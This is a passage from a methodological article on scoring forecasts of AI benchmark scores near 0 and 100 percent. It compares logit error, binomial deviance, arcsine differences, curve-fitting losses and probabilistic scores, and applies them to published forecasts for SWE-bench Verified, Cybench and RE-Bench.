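Testers can clip the outcome to a limit just above 0 or just below 100 percent, add a small number of successes and failures to the counts, or drop the case. The table applies these methods to a forecast of 95 percent and an outcome of 40 out of 40.

| Repair | Score used for the outcome | Logit error |
|---|---|---|
| Add one success and one failure | 97.6% | −0.77 |
| Add half a success and half a failure | 98.8% | −1.45 |
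| Clip at 99% | 99% | −1.65 |
| Clip at 99.9% | 99.9% | −3.96 |
| Clip at 99.99% | 99.99% | −6.27 |
| Drop the case | None | None |

The error ranges from −0.77 to −6.27, even though the forecast and the outcome are the same in every row. The forecast odds are too low by a factor of two with the first repair and by a factor of about 500 with the last clipping limit.

The choice of adjustment can even change which forecast has the smaller error. Suppose a model answered every question correctly, and one forecaster had predicted 90 percent and another 99.5. After adding half a success and half a failure, the errors are −2.20 and +0.90, so 99.5 is closer. After adding one of each, they are −1.52 and +1.58, so 90 is very slightly closer.

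Lin and Xu describe adding half a correct answer and half an incorrect answer as the usual correction for zero counts, but warn that it can have a considerable effect when events are rare. It has a clear advantage over a fixed clipping limit because it adapts to the length of the test. A perfect score becomes 98.8 percent on 40 questions and 99.9 percent on 500, whereas clipping at 99.9 percent treats both tests as if they had 500 questions.

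Warton and Hui (2011), in *The arcsine is asinine*, suggest a related fix for proportions that don't come from counts. They add a small constant, the smallest non-zero value in the data, to the numerator and denominator of the odds. If the smallest non-zero share of wrong answers is one in 40, this is the same as adding one right answer and one wrong answer. They found that the choice of constant might not change a regression's broad conclusions but could change its slope, so they encourage trying several values.

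The tester should add the chosen constant to all outcomes, including those far from 0 or 100 percent. With half a right answer and half a wrong answer added, a forecast of 95 percent has an error of −0.33 if the model gets 39 out of 40 questions right and −1.45 if it gets all 40. One question changes the error by 1.1 logits, so a short test can show little about scores near 100 percent. Forecasts of exactly 0 or 100 percent also need adjusting. The tester can treat the forecast as a count of right answers and add the same two halves.

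Dropping perfect scores avoids choosing a constant but biases the results. Every forecast below 100 percent is too low when the outcome is 100, so dropping these cases removes only underestimates. Likewise, dropping scores of 0 percent removes only overestimates.

### Binomial deviance

Binomial deviance avoids the repair by working with the counts. Suppose the forecast f is treated as the model's chance of getting each question right. The probability of a particular set of answers with a share y right is then f^(ny) × (1−f)^(n(1−y)). No forecast could make those answers more probable than y itself. The deviance per question is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, divided by n:

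deviance = y·ln(y/f) + (1−y)·ln((1−y)/(1−f))

The deviance is zero when f equals y and positive otherwise. When y is 0 or 1, one of its terms vanishes, because x·ln(x) approaches zero as x does. For an outcome of 100 percent, the deviance is −ln(f), which is 0.105 for a forecast of 90 percent, 0.051 for 95 and 0.005 for 99.5. Closer forecasts therefore get smaller errors without any added constant. On 40 questions, a deviance of 0.051 corresponds to a probability of 0.95⁴⁰, so a model with a 95 percent chance of answering each question correctly would get a perfect score about 13 percent of the time.

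The deviance is infinite only if the forecast is 100 percent but the model gets a question wrong, or the forecast is 0 but it gets one right. A straight-line extrapolation capped at 100 often fails this way. The tester should set a cap slightly below 100 before seeing the outcomes, and the cap chosen affects the size of the penalty.

Among the same three survey results, Cybench has by far the worst forecast as measured by deviance per question. Multiplying this value by 2n gives the total deviance, which statisticians usually report.

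| Benchmark | Deviance per question | Total deviance |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 0.095 | 7.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.021 | 20.7 |
| OSWorld | 0.035 | 25.1 |

The per-question figures measure how far off the forecasts were, and the totals measure how strong the evidence is that they were off. Cybench accounts for 63 percent of the sum in the first column and 14 percent in the second. Averaging the per-question figures gives each benchmark equal weight.

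Warton and Hui compare the total deviance left after fitting a model with its degrees of freedom. If the deviance is much greater, the data vary more than binomial sampling would predict. In their example, on the share of fish with empty stomachs, the deviance was 5,005 on 242 degrees of freedom. The survey forecasts weren't fitted to the outcomes, so each result counts as one degree of freedom, and their total deviance is 53.4 on 3 degrees of freedom. Sampling error explains only a small part of these misses, so an interval based on it alone would have been far too narrow.

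For modest errors, deviance is closely related to the logit error:

deviance ≈ ½ × p(1−p) × (logit error)²

The factor p(1−p) shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1, where logits are noisiest, so deviance gives less weight to large logit errors that depend on only a few questions. Unlike the size of the logit error, deviance changes if the forecast and the outcome swap places. Near 100 percent, it penalises overestimates more than underestimates. For example, a forecast of 99 percent against an outcome of 95 percent has a deviance of 0.041, while a forecast of 95 percent against an outcome of 99 percent has a deviance of 0.025.

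The forecast that minimizes expected deviance also differs from the one that minimizes expected squared logit error. It is the mean of the possible scores, as with squared error in points.

### The arcsine difference

An older approach looks for a scale on which sampling error is the same at every score. The arcsine square root comes close:

arcsine error = arcsin(√f) − arcsin(√y)

On the arcsine scale, measured in radians, a score's standard error is about 1/(2√n), so it depends only on the number of questions, n. The scale runs from 0 to 1.57, so scores of 0 and 100 percent need no adjustment. It stretches differences near 0 and 100 percent less than the logit does. A forecast of 95 percent against an outcome of 100 percent has an arcsine error of −0.23, almost the same as the error for Cybench, where the forecast was 62 percent and the outcome was 82 percent.

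The table compares the three approaches for the survey results. The middle column is the square root of the total deviance, which is roughly comparable to a number of standard errors.

| Benchmark | Logit error in standard errors | Square root of total deviance | Arcsine error in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.4 |
| OSWorld | 4.8 | 5.0 | 5.1 |

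The three methods largely agree because none of the scores is very close to 0 or 100 percent. Warton and Hui point out that the constant standard error is a poor approximation near those limits. On 40 questions, the forecast of 95 percent misses the perfect score by 2.9 arcsine standard errors, which would normally suggest odds of several hundred to one against such a high score. If the forecast was right, the actual probability of a perfect score was 13 percent.

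Warton and Hui also object that an arcsine difference has no meaning comparable to a ratio of odds, and that a straight line on the arcsine scale can rise and then fall when converted back to percentages, because the sine function is periodic. If a benchmark's last two scores were 73 and 88 percent, extending the line through them would give forecasts of 97, 99.9, 95 and 84 percent. This rules out the arcsine for extrapolating trends, but not for comparing a forecast with an outcome, since both already lie between 0 and 100 percent.

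The article *Is the ArcSine transformation so asinine in the end* defends the arcsine because the logit doesn't equalise the variance. This is a fair objection to averaging raw logit errors as if they were all equally precise, but a weaker objection to binomial deviance, which accounts for the changing variance. In medicine, Lin and Xu similarly accept arcsine scales for displaying individual studies but prefer binomial models for combining them.

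### Scores with partial credit

Some benchmarks give partial credit, so their scores aren't counts of correct answers. Miller notes that √(p(1−p)/n) tends to overstate the standard error of such scores, and recommends calculating it from the spread of scores across questions. The deviance formula still gives a number for partial-credit scores, but it no longer represents the probability of a set of right and wrong answers.

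Methods Blog's *Stuck between Zero and One* (2019) recommends beta regression for proportions that come from continuous measurements, so the method suits an average of partial marks better than a pass rate. Beta regression models the score with a Beta distribution, which lies between 0 and 1, so the data don't need to be transformed. The standard version can't handle scores of exactly 0 or 1, so those scores still need adjusting.

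| Measure | When it serves | At an outcome of 0 or 100 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point error | Costs depend on the number of tasks completed | Finite |
| Logit error | The question is how fast the odds are improving, and the test has several right and several wrong answers | Infinite |
| Logit error with half a success and half a failure added | As above, with a few outcomes at the ends | Finite, but depends on the constant |
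| Binomial deviance | Scores are pass rates and some are at or near the ends | Finite unless the forecast was certain and wrong |
| Arcsine difference | A quick comparison of scores away from the ends, with nearly equal noise | Finite, but the standard error is unreliable |
| Beta regression | Modelling scores that include partial credit | Needs a repair or an extended model |

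## Fitting a sigmoid and scoring its extrapolation

A tester can use an error measure twice in a backtest, first to fit a curve to past scores and then to score the curve's forecast. To run the backtest, the tester chooses an input for the curve, picks the scores to fit, fits the curve, reads off its value at the target date and compares that value with the outcome.

### Choosing the input

The simplest input is the release date. Forecasters always know the target date, and a trend over time includes every source of progress, such as more computation and better training methods.

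Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is a more direct cause of high scores. But developers rarely publish it for their leading models, and a forecast for a future date would also need a forecast of compute. The scores that models can reach with a given amount of compute may also change. Zhang and colleagues fitted curves to one period's models and tested them on the next period's. The curves fit the newer models well on four of six benchmarks. On MATH Lvl 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, newer models scored above the curve too often in the earliest test.

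Zhang and colleagues also estimated how the best score among 13-billion-parameter models changed over time. On MATH Lvl 5, the estimate rose from 3 to 94 percent between the start and the end of the data, a gain of 6.2 logits. On MMLU-Pro, it rose from 15 to 52 percent, or 1.8 logits. A curve with model size as its only input would predict no gain on either benchmark.

The third option is a measure of ability, such as an Elo rating or a summary of scores on other benchmarks. The forecaster extrapolates ability to the target date, then converts it into a score.

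### Choosing the points

The tester forecasts the frontier score by fitting the curve to past record scores. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) count a model as a frontier point if no model with a lower value of the input has a higher score. With date as the input, this gives the running maximum. With compute as the input, it gives the best score for each training budget and so selects a different set of models.

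There are usually few such points. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) fitted curves to the records on five well-known benchmarks up to December 2025 and had only seven to ten points for each.

With so few points, changes in how the test is run can distort the trend. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that a February 2026 upgrade to the software and token limits for Epoch's own runs raised scores significantly. Changing the prompt can also affect which model holds the record. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.84 percent on SWE-bench Verified with its standard prompt, just below the record of 80.9 percent at the time, and 81.4 percent with a modified prompt.

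A frontier score can't fall, so if the fitted curve is below the current record at the target date, the forecast should be the record.

### Three ways to fit the curve

With a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 100 percent, a logistic curve has two unknowns, a and b:

logit(p) = a + bt

Least squares on raw scores minimises the sum of (y − p)² over a and b, where y is the observed score and p is the curve's score at time t. Least squares on logits minimises the sum of (logit(y) − logit(p))². Fitting by binomial likelihood maximises the probability of the observed numbers of right and wrong answers, which is the same as minimising the total binomial deviance.

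The three methods differ in how much weight they give to scores near 0 or 100 percent. A small miss in logits is about p(1 − p) times as large in raw score, so the raw fit, which squares the raw miss, gives it a weight of [p(1 − p)]². The weight is p(1 − p) in the binomial fit and 1 in the logit fit. The table shows each weight relative to that of the same logit miss at 50 percent.

| Score | Raw least squares | Binomial likelihood | Logit least squares |
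|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.41 | 0.64 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.13 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 95% | 0.04 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.002 | 0.04 | 1 |

Scores equally far above and below 50 percent get the same weight. A score of 1 percent, like one of 99 percent, has almost no influence on the fit to raw scores but as much influence as any other score on the fit to logits.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and its frontier scores at half-year intervals are 1, 8, 35, 60 and 75 percent. The next table shows each fitted curve's values at the first and last of these dates, and its forecast for half a year after the last.

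| Fit | Curve at first date (actual 1) | Curve at last date (actual 75) | Forecast | Forecast if the first score were 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw least squares | 4.8 | 80.0 | 92.3 | 92.0 |
| Binomial likelihood | 3.5 | 80.7 | 93.2 | 92.5 |
| Logit least squares | 1.7 | 83.4 | 95.4 | 93.0 |

The logit fit stays close to the first score but misses the latest one by more than 8 points. The last column shows the forecasts if the earliest model had answered two more questions correctly. The logit forecast rises from 4.6 to 7.0 wrong answers per 100, although those two answers came two and a half years before the target date. The raw forecast rises only from 7.7 to 8.0.

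The binomial fit is a good default because its weights match the sampling error of each score, and it can include scores of exactly 0 or 100 percent. But real progress is also uneven, and sampling error explained only a small part of the misses in the AI Digest survey. If progress typically strays from the curve by τ logits, a logit fit can weight each point by:

1 / (1/(np(1 − p)) + τ²)

With n = 100 questions and τ = 0.5, a score of 1 percent gets about a quarter of the weight of a score of 50 percent, compared with a twenty-fifth in the binomial fit.

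### Fitting in one unit and scoring in another

If a tester fits methods in different units but scores them all in the same unit, the comparison can favour the wrong method. The table shows the RMSE of the three curves on the five scores used to fit them.

| Fit | RMSE in points | RMSE in logits |
|---|---|---|
| Raw least squares | 4.2 | 0.77 |
| Binomial likelihood | 4.7 | 0.63 |
| Logit least squares | 7.1 | 0.45 |

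The raw fit has the smallest error in points and the logit fit has the smallest error in logits because each minimises the error in its own units. All three fits are logistic curves, so the differences in RMSE are not evidence of whether a logistic curve is the right shape. If a tester fitted a logistic curve in logits and a rival curve in raw scores, then compared their errors in points, the rival would have an advantage even if its shape were slightly worse.

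On later data, each fit may not have the smaller error in the unit it was fitted in. If the next score on the made-up benchmark is 94, the raw fit's forecast is 1.7 points too low and the logit fit's is 1.4 points too high. The logit fit is therefore closer in points, but the raw fit is closer in logits, where the errors are −0.27 and +0.29.

To compare curve shapes, the tester should fit them all with the same loss. The tester can also compare complete methods that use different losses, as long as the scoring unit suits the forecast's purpose and the scoring uses only later data.

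### A backtest of six methods

Pimpale and colleagues backtested six ways of forecasting frontier scores. They used 38 language models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The benchmarks were MATH Lvl 5, GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval (following instructions), BBH (varied hard tasks) and MUSR (reasoning about long stories).

The input was either release date or training compute. Developers often train small models for longer than is efficient, to make them cheaper to run, so Pimpale and colleagues adjusted compute to the smallest amount that would have achieved the same training loss. They took this adjustment from an earlier compute-based study. According to them, that study could predict aggregate performance on a large collection of tasks but not on individual tasks.

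For each input, they tried three ways of reaching a benchmark score:

- The one-step method fits a sigmoid directly from the input to the score, using frontier models.
- One two-step method fits a straight line from the input to a model's Elo rating in Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. It then fits a sigmoid from Elo to the score.
- The other two-step method replaces Elo with PC-1, the first principal component of the benchmark scores. This is the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models.

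Pimpale and colleagues fitted the straight lines only to frontier models, but they fitted the second-step sigmoids to all the models, which gave the sigmoids more data. This assumes that ability and score are related in the same way on and off the frontier. When testing PC-1 as a measure of ability, they left out the benchmark they were predicting and calculated PC-1 only from data available at the time.

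They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They then used an expanding window, fitting each method to the first group and testing it on the second, then fitting it to the first two and testing it on the third, and so on. They counted errors only for frontier models. The table gives the RMSE as a proportion, so 0.082 is 8.2 percentage points.

| Input | One step | Two steps, with Elo | Two steps, with PC-1 |
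|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 0.119 | 0.197 | 0.105 |
| Release date | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.082 |

Release date with PC-1 did best, and compute with Elo did worst by a wide margin. Date did better than compute in both two-step methods but slightly worse in the one-step method. The date and compute rows aren't strictly comparable because the frontier depends on the input, so the test models can differ.

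In a separate test, Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all later models, including those off the frontier. Release date was the worst of four predictors, with an RMSE of 0.146, compared with 0.102 for compute, 0.080 for Elo and 0.068 for PC-1. Models released in the same month vary widely in ability, so release date predicts a typical model's score poorly, even if it predicts the best model's score well. Elo and PC-1 also had an advantage because the models' actual ratings were available, whereas a real forecaster would have to predict them first.

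### What the RMSE hides

An RMSE of 8.2 points can correspond to very different errors in logits. A forecast that is 8.2 points too high is off by +0.33 logits if the outcome is 50 percent, but by +1.80 logits if the outcome is 90 percent. In the second case, the forecast implies that 1.8 percent of answers would be wrong, when 10 percent were.

Most of the scores in this backtest were probably near the middle of the scale. Zhang and colleagues estimate that models trained with 10²⁴ calculations can reach between 42 percent (GPQA) and 83 percent (IFEval) on the same six benchmarks. The backtest is therefore weak evidence about how the methods perform near 100 percent.

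The averages also don't show whether forecasts were too high or too low, or whether one benchmark or one period caused most of the error. An RMSE of 0.197 could come from consistently large errors or from a few very large ones. Comparison with a no-change forecast would have shown how much of the later progress each method predicted. If frontier scores rose by only 8 points between groups, an RMSE of 0.082 would be no better than repeating the latest record.

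Pimpale and colleagues warn that some of their test windows were as short as two months, so they had little evidence about longer forecasts. They also had few frontier models, which makes the differences between methods noisy. Yet the forecasts they published in February 2025 were for January 2026, about eleven months ahead.

### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues made these forecasts using release date and Elo. This method came second in the backtest, but almost all leading models had public Elo ratings, while many lacked the benchmark scores needed for PC-1. They forecast scores on three benchmarks that test models as agents: SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench.

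The low forecasts were for models run with a simple harness, and the high forecasts were for the best publicly reported results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33 percent on SWE-bench Verified with the simple harness and 62.2 percent with the best public one, a gap of 1.2 logits. The low forecasts, 54 percent for SWE-bench Verified and 55 percent for Cybench, should therefore be scored only against results from a similar harness.

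The table compares the high forecasts with the best results at the end of 2025, as recorded by Epoch AI.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Outcome | Error in points | Logit error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87 | 80.9 | +6.1 | +0.46 |
| Cybench | 66 | 82 | −16.0 | −0.85 |

The forecast odds were 1.6 times the actual odds on SWE-bench Verified and less than half the actual odds on Cybench. The two forecasts had an RMSE of 12.1 points, compared with 9.5 for the same method in the backtest. Two results are too few to show that the longer horizon caused the difference.

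The median forecasts in the AI Digest survey had errors of +0.55 and −1.03 logits on these benchmarks, so the curve was slightly closer on both. Both methods missed in the same directions, so the trends available in early 2025 may have been misleading.

These errors depend on which forecast and outcome figures are used. The paper's introduction gives a forecast of 85 percent for SWE-bench Verified instead of 87, which would reduce the error to +0.29 logits. For Cybench, Anthropic has also reported scores of 79 percent and, after correcting its grading, 89 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model of late 2025. Those scores would make the error −0.66 or −1.43 logits, so the forecast is too low either way.

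For RE-Bench, Pimpale and colleagues forecast a score of 0.73, and the outcome was 1.13. With their ceiling of 1.67, the error is −0.99 logits. They made only a low forecast for this benchmark and warned that it might be too conservative. They also warned that all their forecasts could be too low because the curves didn't account for models that use more computation while answering. This warning fits the results for Cybench and RE-Bench but not SWE-bench Verified.

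### When scores reached 90 percent

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when scores would reach 90 percent on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, and 1 on RE-Bench, the level of human experts. They estimated the uncertainty by refitting the curves to 10,000 random resamples of the data.

| Benchmark | Target | Best guess | 95% interval | First known result above target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 90% | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 | April 2026 |
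| Cybench | 90% | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 | February 2026 |
| RE-Bench | 1 | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 | By the end of 2025 |

The forecast date for SWE-bench Verified was only about a month too early, even though the forecast score for January was too high. The record barely moved in early 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8 percent in February. In April, Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9 percent, according to *SWE-bench*, a web summary of Anthropic's results. That jump of about 1.3 logits made up for the earlier shortfall.

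The forecast's accuracy also depends on which models are included. Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview. LLM Stats' *SWE-Bench Verified* leaderboard ranks Mythos Preview first and Claude Opus 4.7 second, with 87.6 percent. A forecast about generally available models would therefore have missed by more than a month.

On Cybench, Opus 4.6 averaged 93 percent in February 2026, ten months before the best guess and two months before the interval began. The date is slightly uncertain because Anthropic ran only 37 of the 40 tasks, and the model would have scored 86 percent if it had failed the other three every time. The true date could also be earlier, since Opus 4.5 was at 89 percent by the end of 2025 with the corrected grading.

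The RE-Bench interval contains the outcome but is almost eight years wide, so it would have been hard to miss.

### From logits to years

A logit error can be converted into an approximate error in time. If the forecast curve rises by b logits per year:

error in years ≈ logit error / b

A positive result means the forecast curve reached the actual score too early. The formula gives the exact distance along the curve if the curve is logistic and the logits use its floor and ceiling.

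The published forecasts imply a value for the slope b. On SWE-bench Verified, the curve rose from 87 percent in January 2026 to 90 percent around March. That is 0.30 logits in two months, or about 1.8 per year, so the error of +0.46 logits means the curve was about three months early. On Cybench, the curve rose from 66 percent in January to 90 percent in December, or about 1.7 logits per year, so the error of −0.85 logits means it was about six months late. These slopes are rough because the dates come from the resampled curves, whose medians can differ from the main forecast.

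The Cybench forecast predicted a score of 82 percent six months too late and 90 percent ten months too late. The error grew because actual scores were rising faster than the curve. The formula can't predict this growth because it measures the error at only one score.

Dividing each error by the forecaster's own slope can make comparisons unfair. The AI Digest median implied a gain of only 1.11 logits on Cybench over the year, so its error of −1.03 logits converts to eleven months. The curve's error converts to six months, and most of the difference comes from the survey's slower expected progress. A better comparison divides both errors by the actual gain of 2.14 logits, which gives about six months for the survey and five for the curve.

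### Other curve shapes

The logistic curve is one of several S-shaped curves. The cumulative normal curve, which the probit turns into a straight line, approaches 100 percent faster than the logistic. The Gompertz curve, exp(−exp(−k(t − m))) for a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1, rises quickly from the floor and approaches the ceiling more gradually. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also tries mapping ability to score with a straight line, clipped at 0 and 100 percent.

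In November 2026, Bu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Universal scaling law*, fitted a power law to logit accuracy. They trained a series of language models of increasing size and related compute C to accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings. Their logit includes a floor. In general form, the curve is:

ln((accuracy − floor) / (1 − accuracy)) = E + A × C^β

A logistic curve would have a linear function of ln(C) on the right-hand side. When β is close to zero, C^β is approximately 1 + β ln(C), so the two curves are almost the same over a moderate range of compute. Bu and colleagues found them similar on HellaSwag. Over a wider range they diverge, and if β is negative, the logit levels off at E, which keeps accuracy below 100 percent.

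The table shows how much the curve's shape can affect the extrapolation. All five made-up curves start at 50 percent and reach 73.1 percent after one step. For the power law, each step multiplies compute by ten, and β is −0.1.

| Curve | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped straight line | 73.1 | 96.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Normal curve | 73.1 | 89.1 | 96.8 | 99.3 |
| Logistic | 73.1 | 88.1 | 95.3 | 98.2 |
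| Gompertz | 73.1 | 86.8 | 93.8 | 97.1 |
| Power law on the logit | 73.1 | 85.7 | 91.9 | 94.9 |

At step 4, the forecasts are all within about 5 points of each other, but the power law implies about seven times as many wrong answers as the normal curve.

Past scores rarely show which shape is right. Krakauer compared logistic, Gompertz and straight-line fits using AIC, a measure that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. A lower AIC is better, and a difference of less than about 2 is usually treated as a near-tie.

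| Benchmark | Records | Logistic | Gompertz | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 |
| GSM8K | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 |
| MATH | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 |
| HumanEval | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 |

The logistic and Gompertz curves are nearly tied on every benchmark. The straight line is clearly better on MATH and clearly worse on GPQA Diamond, and the other three benchmarks don't distinguish the shapes well. The GPQA result is weaker than it looks, because the two S-shaped curves have four parameters each and only eight points to fit. The standard small-sample correction, counting only the curves' own parameters, would cut the logistic curve's lead over the line from 13 to 2. The logistic curve's fitted ceiling of 92 percent was also below the record of 93.2 percent as of December 2025.

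*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) fits a two-parameter exponential trend to models' time horizons. With only 12 frontier models, a more flexible curve would be more likely to overfit than to predict accurately.

Comparing scores on two benchmarks can provide some evidence about the curve's shape. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared six AI systems' scores on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The drop in score on the harder test was roughly the same across systems on the logit and probit scales, but not on linear and logarithmic scales. This supports S-shaped curves over straight lines, though six systems is a very small sample, and the comparison doesn't favour the logistic curve over the normal one.

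Zhang and colleagues tested the sigmoid on later models, but only within the range of compute they had already fitted. The sigmoid's average loss was 0.00493. Dividing compute into bins and predicting one constant score for each did almost as well, at 0.00500, while predicting a single constant for all models gave 0.00623. Bins can't extrapolate, so their near match with the sigmoid is weak evidence about which curve to trust beyond the fitted range.

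A better test would fit each shape to scores in the middle of the scale and compare the forecasts with outcomes near the ceiling. The comparison would still depend on the unit of error. If the outcome at step 4 in the made-up example were 98 percent, the normal curve would miss by +1.3 points and the power law by −3.1, so the normal curve would look much better. In logits, the errors would be +1.08 and −0.97, so the power law would be slightly closer.

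## Scoring probability forecasts of a bounded score

So far each forecast has been a single number. A forecaster can also give a range or a full probability distribution, which shows how sure they are. The usual ways of building these forecasts go wrong near 0 or 100 percent.

### Intervals that run past 100 percent

A common method uses the typical size of past errors to set a symmetric range around the forecast. The best forecasting method in Pimpale and colleagues' backtest had an RMSE of 8.2 points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an 80 percent interval is the forecast plus or minus 10.5 points. That interval runs from 39.5 to 60.5 for a forecast of 50 percent, and from 86.5 to 107.5 for a forecast of 97 percent. In the second case, 36 percent of the probability lies on impossible scores above 100.

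Two quick repairs create new problems. Moving the probability of scores above 100 to exactly 100 gives a perfect score a 36 percent chance, though the forecaster may think a perfect score very unlikely. Deleting that probability and scaling up the rest lowers the median from 97 to about 93.

Thompson (1989) warns that ignoring a variable's bounds can lead to unbelievable forecasts and intervals, and proposes a logistic transformation that keeps them within the bounds. The statistician can set the bounds by judgement, so the method also works for a ceiling below 100 percent.

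### Building the interval in logits

In *Forecasting within limits*, Hyndman recommends the same approach with a scaled logit, the adjusted logit from the section on floors and ceilings. The forecaster builds the distribution in logits, which have no limits, then converts its quantiles back to scores. A quantile is the value the outcome has a stated chance of falling at or below, so the 90th percentile in logits converts to the 90th percentile of the score.

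If the distribution in logits is itself logistic, which is bell-shaped with slightly heavier tails than the normal, the quantile at level τ is:

logit(q) = logit(median) + s × ln(τ/(1 − τ))

Here s sets the width of the distribution. With s = 0.5, the odds are a third of the median's at the 10th percentile and three times the median's at the 90th. Each percentile is therefore 1.10 logits from the median, somewhat wider than the 0.83 logits for a normal distribution whose standard deviation is the AI Digest survey's RMSE of 0.65 logits.

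The section on logit errors compared forecasts of 80 and 97 percent for a model that scored 90 percent. The table gives each forecast a distribution with s = 0.5.

| Quantile | Low forecast | High forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 57.1% | 91.5% |
| Median | 80.0% | 97.0% |
| 90th percentile | 92.3% | 99.0% |

The two intervals are equally wide in logits, but the first covers 35 points and the second covers 7. The high forecast's interval extends 5.5 points below its median and 2 points above it.

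Real forecasts can be lopsided in percentage points but nearly symmetric in logits. The page for Barnett's question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), on the forecasting platform Metaculus, also lists a crowd forecast for QuALITY, a reading comprehension test. The central estimate for 2030 is 96.9 percent, with a range of 92.6 to 98.8. The range extends 4.3 points down and 1.9 points up, but 0.92 down and 0.97 up in logits. Only 11 people contributed to that forecast. The crowd's range for 2040 is less even in logits, extending 1.44 down and 1.10 up.

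### Pinball loss

Pinball loss scores one quantile at a time. For a quantile q at level τ and an outcome y:

pinball loss = τ × (y − q) if the outcome is above the quantile

pinball loss = (1 − τ) × (q − y) if it is at or below the quantile

At the 90th percentile, the loss per point is nine times as large for an outcome above the forecast quantile as for one below it. A forecaster therefore minimises the expected loss by reporting the true 90th percentile. At the median, the loss is half the absolute error.

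To score in logits, the tester replaces q and y with their logits. The true quantile is still the best report, because the logit of a quantile is the same quantile of the logits. Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel (2022) explain in *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* that any score that makes the true quantile the best report can take this form, with some increasing function applied to q and y, so points and logits are two of many valid choices.

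The choice affects how much each miss counts. When the outcome is 90 percent, the losses for the two forecasts are:

| Quantile | Low forecast, points | High forecast, points | Low forecast, logits | High forecast, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 3.29 | 1.36 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Median | 5.00 | 3.50 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| 90th percentile | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Average | 2.84 | 1.92 | 0.21 | 0.35 |

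The high forecast is better in points, but the low forecast is better in logits. In points, the low forecast has a large loss at its 10th percentile, which is 33 points below the outcome. In logits, most of the high forecast's loss comes from its median.

As with single-number forecasts, scoring in logits gives more weight to benchmarks near the ceiling. A median forecast of 99 percent for an outcome of 95 has the same error in points as a median of 54 for an outcome of 50, but about ten times the error in logits.

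### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score, or log score, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the outcome. For a continuous quantity, it uses the probability density (the probability per unit of the scale). Higher is better here, although some authors reverse the sign.

Changing from scores to logits changes the density, because a narrow range of scores around y is 1/(y(1 − y)) times as wide in logits but contains the same probability. Therefore:

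density in logits = density in scores × y(1 − y)

log score in logits = log score in scores + ln(y(1 − y))

The last term depends only on the outcome, so it is the same for every forecaster. In the worked example, the log scores on the proportion scale are 1.12 for the low forecast and 0.39 for the high one. On the logit scale, both are 2.41 lower, at −1.29 and −2.01. The difference is 0.72 on both scales, which means the low forecast gave the outcome about twice the density. As Bosse and colleagues point out, the log score doesn't require a choice of scale.

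The extra term cancels out of a comparison only when the forecasters predict the same outcomes. When forecasts are scored in proportions, the term adds 1.39 to the score at an outcome of 50 percent and 4.62 at 99 percent, even if the forecasts are equally good in logits. A forecaster who predicts only nearly saturated benchmarks would therefore seem better than one who predicts benchmarks in the middle of the scale. Scoring in logits removes this advantage.

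A perfect score has an infinite logit. To handle this on a 40-task benchmark, where possible scores are 2.5 points apart, the tester can treat 40 out of 40 as any score above 98.75 percent and use the probability of that range. The high forecast gives the range 14 percent, for a log score of −1.94, and the low forecast gives it 0.26 percent, for a log score of −5.97. The probability of a range is the same in points and logits, and this method doesn't require adding half-successes.

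The log score has two practical drawbacks. It gives minus infinity to a forecast that put zero probability on what happened, so one such forecast can make the whole average minus infinity. It also needs a density, but many forecasters publish only a few quantiles. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* notes that a tester would have to interpolate between them. Platforms that collect full distributions avoid that problem. Metaculus, for example, bases its main scores on the log score, according to its *Scores FAQ*.

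### The continuous ranked probability score

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the whole distribution. For each possible threshold z, it takes the stated probability that the score will be z or lower, F(z), and compares it with what happened:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz

The term 1[y ≤ z] is 1 if the outcome y was at or below z and 0 otherwise. A lower CRPS is better. For a forecast of a single number, the CRPS is the absolute error, and for a distribution it is twice the average pinball loss over all quantile levels.

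| Score | Low forecast | High forecast | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score, proportions | 1.12 | 0.39 | Low |
| Log score, logits | −1.29 | −2.01 | Low |
| CRPS, points | 6.4 | 4.8 | High |
| CRPS, logits | 0.49 | 0.85 | Low |

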